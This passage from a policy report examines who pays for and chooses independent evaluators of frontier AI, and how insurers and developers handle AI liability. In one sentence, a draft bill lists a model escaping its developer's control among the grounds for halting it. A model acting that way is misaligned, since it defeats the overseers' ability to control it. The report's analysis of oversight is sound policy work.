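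Charities also pay for tests that a regulator needs. Apart Research's six-month project was meant to give the AI Office measurements before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Founders Pledge made another grant to FAR.AI, a research non-profit, for manipulation evaluations that it was developing for an AI Office consortium. In these cases philanthropists paid for work that a public budget might be expected to cover. They could do so quickly, but nobody can oblige them to pay again next year. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls charitable support in general unpredictable and insufficient for a growing system of testers.

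### Developers' fees, free computing and pooled money

The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members hire outside assessors to confirm the developer's own results, to test the model with the assessors' own methods, or to supply specialists or extra staff during busy periods. The third service resembles ordinary contracting, since the developer would otherwise do the work itself. Outside funders have more reason to pay for the first two, because those services help the public judge the developer's claims.

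Epoch does paid work for AI developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, for which it has evaluated models, and OpenAI, for which it audited the data in FrontierMath in 2026. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that its donors don't subsidise clients that could easily afford the full price. It puts any profit into public research.

A developer that pays for a benchmark may also get access to its questions and answers. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath questions, after Epoch AI had approached several other possible funders. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns those questions and can see the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch held back. Without OpenAI's money, the benchmark might have been smaller or finished later. But a developer that has the answers could train a model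 on them, deliberately or not, so its score on those questions is weaker evidence than its score on the 50 it has not seen.

METR refuses money from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* extends the refusal to gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. METR's founder, Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

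METR does accept access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the units of text by which developers meter the use of a model, so free tokens amount to free computing. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. They cost a developer only the expense of running its own machines, while METR would have to pay the market price. METR could lose this support if relations with a company went bad, and Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives.

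Several developers can also fund evaluations together. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a handful of philanthropists, to support independent researchers who develop new evaluations. No single company controls what researchers paid from such a fund may find. The fund is small, however, at less than half of what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch in one month of 2026. The Tech Policy Press article proposes a larger fund that would pay independent assessors with joint contributions from frontier developers. No company would then pay its own tester directly, though the industry as a whole would still be paying.

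### What the new state laws require

Illinois is the only American state that requires developers to pay for independent audits. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws on frontier models by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that neither California nor New York requires them. New York's RAISE Act therefore leaves each developer to decide whether to hire and pay for an auditor.

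The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, requires some AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The rule covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. It applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The company must show it everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take nothing away. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

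Under the Act, the developer "may compensate" the auditor, but the Act does not require payment or set a price. Neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. In practice, a developer that must retain an auditor will almost always pay one, but the clause does not prevent a charity from covering the cost or a non-profit such as METR from auditing for free.

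The audit is also narrower than an evaluation. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and checks whether it follows the law, which requires it to publish and obey a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess those risks, but a company that rarely hires outside testers could comply by explaining why. The Illinois law will therefore create steady demand for auditors from 2028, but its effect on spending for outside tests of the models themselves is much less certain.

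A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. If a thorough audit costs more than $1 million, the first fine alone gives a company little reason to buy one. Companies have other reasons to comply, including avoiding the publicity of a lawsuit from the state's attorney general.

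Illinois also charges developers for the state's own work. From 1 January 2027, each large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a "pro rata" share of the Illinois Emergency Management Agency's expected costs of administering the Act, plus any shortfall from earlier years. The Act does not specify whether shares depend on revenue or the number of models, or are equal for all developers. A developer that does not file owes $1,000 for each day of delay, and one that does not pay also owes the missing amount.

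This charge spares taxpayers the cost of supervision, but it does not fund any evaluator. It also does not fall when a developer tests more carefully, so unlike a risk-based premium, it does not reward careful testing.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models, according to a summary by Charnock and colleagues. This duty falls on the developer, which suggests that the developer also pays unless a public body or a charity offers to do the work.

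### Federal drafts and the promises of September 2026

Under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, Congress would give CAISI $100 million a year, ten times the most it allowed the institute in 2024. Developers would have to retain a licensed verifier, a private organisation that the government has approved to check AI systems. Taxpayers would fund the government's own testing, and developers would presumably pay their verifiers, as they pay their financial auditors. Some proposals would also give verified developers a safe harbour, which would make the fee worth paying. Such a law might also satisfy Illinois's Act, which lets developers comply through a federal law designated by the state's agency if that law requires equivalent independent audits. Developers could then pay for one audit instead of two.

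In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He offered them desks, company laptops, ongoing access and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access.

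Charnock and colleagues suggest template contracts and a dedicated liaison at each company to reduce the developer's cost of hosting evaluators, which is separate from the evaluators' salaries. They want evaluators to be present continuously because internal systems change quickly. A continuous presence also avoids paying set-up costs for every new visit. They want the contract to settle access, security, independence and legal protection. They mention payment only under independence, where they ask evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any reward that depends on the outcome.

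METR takes no money from AI companies, so its donors must have covered its share of the work during the two visits in 2026, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Permanent teams would be harder to fund this way. American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. If METR kept two people at each of the five developers with which it has piloted risk assessments, it would need ten, more than a third of the 27 technical staff it lists. At the assumed $400,000 each, they would cost $4 million a year.

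The charities that already fund evaluators could easily afford a few million dollars a year, and the sum is trivial for developers. It may be harder to find ten people who understand frontier systems and will accept limits on joining the companies they inspect. Alternatively, the government could employ the evaluators and recover the cost from developers through fees, as American bank and nuclear regulators do with the institutions they inspect. Developers would then pay for inspections without choosing the inspectors.

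The White House has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is not legally enforceable, so an auditor would depend on each company's willingness to hire it, give it access and, normally, pay it. A company that disliked an auditor's conclusions could stop paying without breaking any law.

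Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill that would give evaluators far more power. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, citing Politico, independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would determine whether a model meets the conditions for halting it. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could then ask federal judges in Washington to stop the model.

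According to Truthout, AI companies could pay these evaluators' salaries, which it calls a conflict of interest. How serious the conflict is depends on details missing from the article. If developers paid a fee to the department, and the department hired the evaluators and set their pay, a developer could not punish an unwelcome finding by withholding money. If each developer paid the people assigned to its own models, it would be funding the officials whose findings could lead a court to stop its product.

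## Evaluators chosen and paid by the companies they test

The main argument for outside funding is that evaluators become lenient when the developers that hire them can also replace them, even if nobody offers a bribe. Evaluators that depend on fees need repeat business, and a developer that dislikes a report can give the next contract to someone else. Most developers would rather have a report that lets them release a model on schedule, so evaluators known for leniency win more work, and strict ones have to lower their standards or lose clients.

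The argument can fail at any step. An evaluator with more clients than it can serve loses little if one leaves. A developer cannot switch evaluators if only one organisation has the right skills. A developer may also prefer a strict evaluator, either to find faults before its users do or because customers trust strict reports more. But customers can reward strictness only if they can recognise it, and outsiders rarely see the records behind a report.

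Shopping around for an evaluator can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model should fail a safety test, and each of five evaluators has a 20 per cent chance of passing it by mistake. A developer assigned one evaluator at random gets a wrong pass 20 per cent of the time. If it can instead hire all five and publish only the report it likes, that rises to 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because five full evaluations of a frontier model would be slow and expensive. However, a developer may learn how lenient an evaluator is from a preliminary conversation, which costs almost nothing.

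### Credit ratings before the financial crisis

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In the years before 2008, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into new securities and paid agencies to rate them. Many investors could hold only highly rated securities, so top ratings were very valuable to banks, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could hire another. When American house prices fell, many top-rated securities lost much of their value.

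*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies suggesting that commercial pressure affected credit ratings. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing securities judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and that the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

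Griffin and Tang's result is harder to dismiss, because the agency's staff had the better judgement available. But the agencies also relied on models that underestimated how many mortgages could default together, which would have inflated ratings no matter who paid for them.

Three agencies dominated the market. Duflo and colleagues conclude from American experience that even very concentrated markets, where large firms should in theory protect their reputations, do not keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight. AI developers also draw on a small group of outside evaluators, so reputation alone may not keep AI evaluations reliable either.

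Reforms in auditing and credit rating have mostly left clients choosing and paying the firms that assess them. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, according to Tech Policy Press. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created an oversight body for auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audited. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, wanted companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which rating agencies charged in advance, which made it less attractive to seek several ratings and pay only for the most favorable. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed auditors'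 incentives, so they tested one.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Starting in 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The state's environmental regulator certified the auditors and could decertify them for false reports. No audit firm could check the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. This suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements.

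The researchers ran the experiment with the regulator in 2009 and 2010, covering all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. About half, picked at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements, and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

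Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their boiler smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The new system cut these false passes by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

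About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

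The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator set penalties. It rarely threatened to close a factory that was slightly over a limit, but more than 70 per cent of its actions against factories at over ten times the limit were closure warnings or orders to cut off their utilities. Factories responded to more honest reports mainly when they risked a severe penalty. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300.

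The trial does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. They argue that the changes reinforce one another, since an auditor whose work nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and an auditor who is checked but hired by the factories still gains from a reputation for leniency. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which is separate evidence for the bonus.

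In January 2015, the regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also attributes the change to the trial.

### What carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial on AI evaluators, so the case that they are lenient rests on analogy. The biggest difference between the two settings is in measurement. A second team can retest a factory's waste water within days, and it could also rerun an AI benchmark, but whether a company's safeguards are adequate is a matter of judgement on which two honest experts may disagree. The developer may also have changed the model before the second team arrives. Repeat checks would work better if developers had to keep the tested version of each model and the records of every run.

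Evaluators depend on developers for more than fees. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can test a model only if the developer allows it. If a charity pays an evaluator's salaries, the evaluator no longer needs the developer's fee, but the developer still chooses the evaluator. The experiment in Gujarat changed both who paid the auditors and who chose them.

Developers sometimes want alarming test results. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that these can advertise how capable a model is. He adds that they appeal to journalists, company founders and social media users, which puts pressure on evaluators to favour tests likely to produce them. Leicht notes that the foundations that fund many evaluators also fund policy groups that campaign for more evaluations, so outside money can bring conflicts of interest too.

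If a good report protects a developer from lawsuits or satisfies a regulator, the developer has a clearer reason to look for an evaluator likely to pass it.

### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Several American laws and bills would attach legal consequences to the work of licensed private verifiers, also known as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Connecticut will license up to five in a pilot starting in July 2027. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 as the successor to the draft Great American AI Act, would require the largest developers to retain a verifier. Developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers.

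Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, objects in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that this repeats the mistake of the credit ratings market. He notes that supporters of IVOs expect competition to improve the verifiers' work, but thinks it would make them more lenient, because a verifier needs repeat business and a developer can search for one that grades gently. A safe harbour would make this worse, because it would give a developer a reason to do only what earns the legal shield, whereas ordinary liability gives it a reason to reduce harm by any method worth its cost.

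Supporters answer that the government can revoke the licences of lenient verifiers. Weil replies that, to do this, an agency would need enough expertise to question technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such an agency would have much less need for private verifiers.

The most detailed reply to Weil is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It accepts that developers might shop for lenient verifiers, but argues that IVOs differ from the rating agencies, which issuers paid and nobody supervised. IVOs would work under a public licence. Connecticut's law and a bill in Ohio also forbid a verifier's staff from owning shares in the companies they check or working for them. The Ohio bill would withdraw the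 legal benefit from a developer that misled its verifier.

The CSIS paper discloses funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the IVO model. Fathom also promotes the model to legislators, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the state's bill on IVOs. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill as law from 9 September, although Weil had reported in July that it had failed. The funding is a reason to check the reply's claims, though it does not make them wrong.

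The rating agencies had some government supervision. The SEC had officially recognised some of them since 1975, and its rules gave their ratings legal weight. Congress gave the SEC formal oversight powers in 2006 but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings. Gujarat's pollution auditors also held public licences, yet 29 per cent of their readings were false passes. In both cases, the licensing body did little to check the work. If the government regularly repeated some of the tests under an IVO regime, that regime would be much closer to Gujarat's reformed system.

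A ban on owning shares in developers doesn't remove the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by them, because a verifier still loses income when a developer leaves. The ban may also exclude useful people. Tech Policy Press points out that some skilled assessors come from AI companies and may hold shares that they cannot sell for some time.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the builder, tester and standard-setter as three separate entities, but the builder would still be the tester's paying customer.

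CSIS is more persuasive when it argues that an insurer relying on a verifier's report would have its own money at risk. Weil would build the system around this incentive by requiring developers to carry liability insurance, and insurers could then hire the evaluators. An insurer that accepted a lenient report would have to pay the resulting claims. Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest tests of electrical equipment.

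Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, but Weil argues that this arrangement suits AI less well. Buyers of electrical goods are usually the people a fault would hurt, so manufacturers need a mark that buyers trust, whereas AI accidents often hurt bystanders. He accepts that insurers would have little reason to assess extreme catastrophes accurately, because they could not pay for one. For those risks, he wants targeted public oversight, a requirement that insurers disclose their risk assessments, and liability for false ones.

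### Changing who pays and who chooses

Other proposals would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer without relying on an insurer. They differ in who funds the evaluations and who receives the findings.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sees the results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an evaluator | The developer | The developer | The developer, and others if law or contract requires it | Shopping for leniency |
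| Pooled assessment fund | Developers jointly, perhaps with charities | The fund | Depends on the fund's rules | Free riding |
| Consortium | Members and any donors | The consortium | Members, and others if they agree | Capture by developers |
| Levy spent by a regulator | Every developer, by law | The regulator | The regulator | Capture, or diversion of the money |
| Random assignment | Developers, through fixed fees into a pool | A draw among approved evaluators | The regulator and the developer | Too few qualified evaluators |
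| Direct public testing | Taxpayers | The government, which uses its own staff | The government and usually the developer | Budget cuts and slow hiring |

The pooled fund in Tech Policy Press' plan would collect about 0.05 per cent of each leading company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. Capital spending has since grown quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend roughly $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The same rate would raise about $360 million from them if all of it counted as AI development. But the formula would miss much of the activity of developers that rent their computing, because the data centres appear in other companies' accounts.

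An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid breaking competition law when rivals pool their money. The fund would choose the assessors, move them to another company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. It would also need rules on who sees the reports, because paying for testing would solve only part of the problem if each developer could keep bad results private.

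Joining the plan is voluntary. Suppose each dollar of shared testing is worth 40 cents to each of five developers, because it improves methods and public trust for all of them. If all five contribute a dollar, each gets $2 of value. But a developer that withholds its dollar loses only 40 cents of value, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A company that fears a bad report has another reason to stay out. Companies that join can threaten to leave, which puts the fund in much the same position as an evaluator that needs repeat business.

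*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a consortium whose members include developers and outside evaluators. Besides paying for tests, it would set priorities, allocate evaluations and accredit evaluators. It would also make access simpler to arrange. Five developers and ten evaluators need up to 50 agreements if they deal with one another directly, but only 15 if each deals with the consortium.

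The consortium could also assign evaluators to neglected subjects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the outside evaluators working with leading developers seemed to concentrate entirely on extreme risks and paid little attention to other kinds of widespread harm. But member developers would help decide what the consortium tests, and could steer it away from subjects that embarrass them. Voting rules could limit this, for example by excluding developers from decisions about accreditation. Developers would then have less reason to join or share sensitive information.

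A levy avoids free riding because the law requires every developer to pay. The regulator could use the money to hire evaluators and receive their reports directly. The main danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A handful of companies would provide all the revenue, employ many of the experts the regulator needed to consult, and lobby the legislators who set the rate. Legislators might also spend the money on something else in a difficult year. Fixing the rate in statute and reserving the money for testing would make both capture and diversion of the money harder, but a later legislature could still change these rules.

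Random assignment can work with either a levy or a pooled fund, but it is difficult in AI because few evaluators are qualified. If only three organisations can test whether a model helps to make biological weapons, and one of them has a conflict of interest, only two are left to draw from. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An evaluator assigned for three years would have time to learn a developer's systems, and the developer could not dismiss it after a bad report. But three years is also long enough for the two to become friendly, so repeat checks by someone else would still be useful.

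A draw also needs a way to make companies take part. In Gujarat, roughly three in ten eligible factories filed no audit report in a given year under either system, even though they could be closed for it. Some argued that the rules didn't apply to them. If an AI developer could refuse the evaluator it drew, or delay access until a model was already on sale, the draw would achieve little.

Public bodies that run tests themselves don't need to win business from developers. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine systems of evaluation in other industries and recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings, where the information is sensitive and a developer's claims are expensive to verify. Private firms under public oversight could do governance audits,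 security audits and tests that only require using the model from outside.

The government can also separate writing tests from running them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop evaluations. Government staff can write them, government staff can work with contractors, the government can give grants to outsiders, or the AI company can write its own. A company that writes the test for its own model has a conflict of interest even if a public body runs it, because the choice of questions can decide the result.

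Public testing depends on annual budgets, which a new government can cut. Taxpayers also bear a cost that companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay, and those companies may reduce their own testing in response. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for evaluations, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. At $400,000 each, the cost assumed earlier for a private evaluator, 300 people would cost $120 million a year, more than the $100 million that the draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI for all its work. Civil service salaries would reduce the bill but slow hiring, because frontier developers want many of the same people and can pay them far more. Fees on developers could replace taxpayer funding, and could pay for higher salaries if the legislature exempted the testers from ordinary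 pay scales.

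## What private insurers cover and what developers carry themselves

Weil's plan for insurers to hire the evaluators assumes that insurers will have enough money at stake to want honest tests. In late 2026 they have little at stake in frontier AI. Developers hold ordinary business policies, including general liability insurance, which pays for injuries to other people and damage to their property, and cyber insurance, which pays for hacks and lost data. Only a few insurers sell cover designed for AI.

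### How much cover developers can buy

OpenAI has obtained cover for emerging AI risks with the help of Aon, a large insurance broker. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites people familiar with the policy who put the cover at up to $300 million, and another who said the amount was much lower. They all agreed that it fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might have to pay.

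Specialist AI policies are smaller still, with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per client, according to CSIS. A developer can buy from several insurers, each covering a different layer of the loss, but it would need 30 policies of $50 million to pay a $1.5 billion claim. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said in the Hindustan Times article that the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His statement alone doesn't prove a shortage, because he profits when demand exceeds supply.

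Anthropic, which buys insurance, filed the prospectus for its public share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October 2026. It warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said that it might fail to get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", according to a National Law Review article on the filing. Companies selling shares routinely list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, but this warning is consistent with what brokers and insurers say.

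A $50 million policy can still help a developer reassure investors and regulators, because it shows that an outsider examined the risk and accepted some of it. But the reassurance is limited, since the insurer loses $50 million whether an accident costs $50 million or $5 billion. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to look for faults that make accidents likely, but not to work out how far the damage could exceed $50 million.

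### Paying claims with investors' money

Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits. A developer would set aside part of the money it had raised by selling shares to pay claims. EconoFact, a website where academics explain economic policy, calls this "self-insuring". The term is generous, since nobody else takes on any of the risk. Shareholders would bear the cost of claims with or without the fund, which mainly stops the company from spending the money on something else first.

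Self-insurance avoids moral hazard because the developer's own money remains at risk, but it leaves the developer with no outside insurer to inspect it. A company can also self-insure more formally by setting up a captive, a subsidiary whose only job is to insure its parent. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already have captives and expects other large AI companies to follow. A captive keeps reserves, which helps claimants, but it has the same drawback because it answers to the company whose conduct it would have to police.

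The largest known payment by a frontier developer is Anthropic's settlement with authors who had sued it for pirating half a million books. In September 2025 it agreed to pay them $1.5 billion, according to S&P Global, or about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees. A court approved the settlement in July 2026. Anthropic had paid $300 million during 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports from the prospectus.

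CSIS describes the settlement payment as coming from Anthropic's own balance sheet, while EconoFact says it is unclear how much the company will pay directly. The published debt does not show whether insurers will cover part of the payment, because a company normally records everything it owes to claimants even if it expects an insurer to reimburse some of it. The settlement is also weak evidence of what an accident would cost, because it concerns how Anthropic trained its models.

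Anthropic can easily afford a bill of this size. Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had $131 billion on hand, of which the settlement takes about 1 per cent and a $10 billion accident would take about 8 per cent. But Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $807 billion on computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some of those agreements are conditional. If a disaster made investors withdraw, accident victims would have to compete with the company's suppliers for the remaining money.

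### Why insurers hold back

Insurers use nine conditions, the Berliner criteria, to judge whether they can insure a new kind of risk. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, which concluded that generative AI fails three of them outright because insurers cannot say how large the biggest loss could be, how often losses will happen, or what their clients are doing with AI. Most of the other conditions are also in doubt.

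Lawsuits and recorded incidents involving AI are rising, but insurers cannot work out what to charge from these counts. Testudo counted nearly eleven times as many American lawsuits over generative AI by 2025 as in 2021, according to CSIS. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025. Yet IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) reports that the insurer Allianz Commercial would not rank AI among the 20 largest causes of its claims. Allianz thinks this understates the problem, partly because insurers file many AI losses under older headings such as cyber or product liability. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property, while most recorded incidents involve misinformation. Insurers can learn little from either about the likely cost of an AI agent attacking a hospital's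 computers.

According to CSIS, insurers also cannot see which models a client runs, what it uses them for, or whether its claimed safeguards exist. Besides moral hazard, this causes adverse selection, in which the riskiest clients are the most eager to buy insurance and the insurer cannot tell them apart from the rest. If the insurer raises its price to cover the risky clients' claims, careful clients leave, and those who remain are riskier on average.

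Correlated losses are the hardest problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million policies to 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a total loss in any year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 1 in 500, so $20 million is enough to pay nearly any year's claims. Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses rely on the same AI model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing for everyone at once. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but one year in a hundred, on average, the insurer owes $1 billion.

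The insurer now needs 50 times as much money in reserve, and its investors want a return for putting that money at risk. At 8 per cent a year, that return would be $1.6 million in the independent case and $80 million in the correlated one. The premium needed to cover claims and investors' returns rises from about $11,600 to $90,000 per client, for a policy that pays out $10,000 a year on average. Many clients would refuse to buy at that price. An insurer that charged less could not pay investors enough to hold the full reserve, so a failure of the model could bankrupt it.

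Insurers usually pass such risks to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers and spread the losses across many countries and industries. That works badly if businesses everywhere depend on the same few models, cloud providers and data centres, as Allianz says they increasingly do. A fault in a popular model could also lead to claims under several kinds of policy, such as the customers' cyber insurance and the developer's liability insurance, and an insurer that had sold both would have to pay under both.

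Some of the alarm about insurability is probably exaggerated. EconoFact points out that existing cyber and general liability policies cover many AI risks. Trout argues that every new risk starts without loss data, that insurers can test an AI system much more cheaply than a nuclear plant, and that they already know what a copyright lawsuit costs. He adds that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while the latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years.

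His argument is convincing for frequent, modest losses, such as a customer service chatbot giving wrong answers, because an insurer can run thousands of sample conversations and count the errors. It is weaker for catastrophes. The nuclear estimate was tested against only a handful of accidents. Reactors also changed slowly, while an AI developer may replace its main model several times during a typical one-year policy.

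### The 2026 exclusions

Most ordinary business insurance policies do not mention AI, so they neither promise nor refuse to pay for AI losses. Insurers call this silent cover. According to Aon, more than 90 per cent of the AI risk that insurance covers is covered this way. Insurers charged nothing extra for silent cover, and many now want the option to remove it.

Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes what each removes from a general liability policy.

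| Form | Claims it removes when generative AI is involved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel | A shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury | An AI-written advertisement falsely accuses a rival of fraud |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a business's products or finished work | A heater built to an AI-generated design sets fire to a house |

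The forms mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they would affect a developer most severely. Because its main product is generative AI, CG 35 08 could remove nearly all of its cover for injuries caused by its products.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS, citing the technology news site The Information, reports that state regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. But a filing only gives an insurer the right to use the wording. A spokesman for the American insurer AIG said it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, and the Bloomberg Law article says insurers have made limited use of AI exclusions so far. CSIS expects that these exclusions could become normal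 in the next round of renewals.

How broadly an exclusion applies depends on its exact wording. One that removes claims "for" AI-generated content applies to fewer cases than one that removes claims "arising out of" it. Under the broader wording, an insurer might refuse to pay for a warehouse accident because a manager had used a chatbot to draft the shift rota. However, EconoFact notes that an insurer may struggle to prove that AI was involved at all, for instance in writing the code that hackers used.

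Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has written to leading insurers calling AI exclusions a "backward step" and says it will advise clients to move away from insurers that impose them. Marsh acts for insurance buyers, so it was likely to object. Cyber insurance followed a similar path. Policies first covered cyber losses without mentioning them, then excluded them, and a separate market for cyber policies followed. According to CSIS, that market took about 20 years to mature.

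A separate market for AI cover has begun to form. Cowbell, an American insurer, will sell small and medium-sized businesses a policy for AI agents from January 2027, covering errors such as misdirected payments and exposed data, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The Bloomberg Law article warns that some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the client cannot explain. Nobody can fully explain how a frontier model reaches its outputs, so this exclusion could make a policy nearly worthless to a frontier developer.

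### What contracts leave with customers

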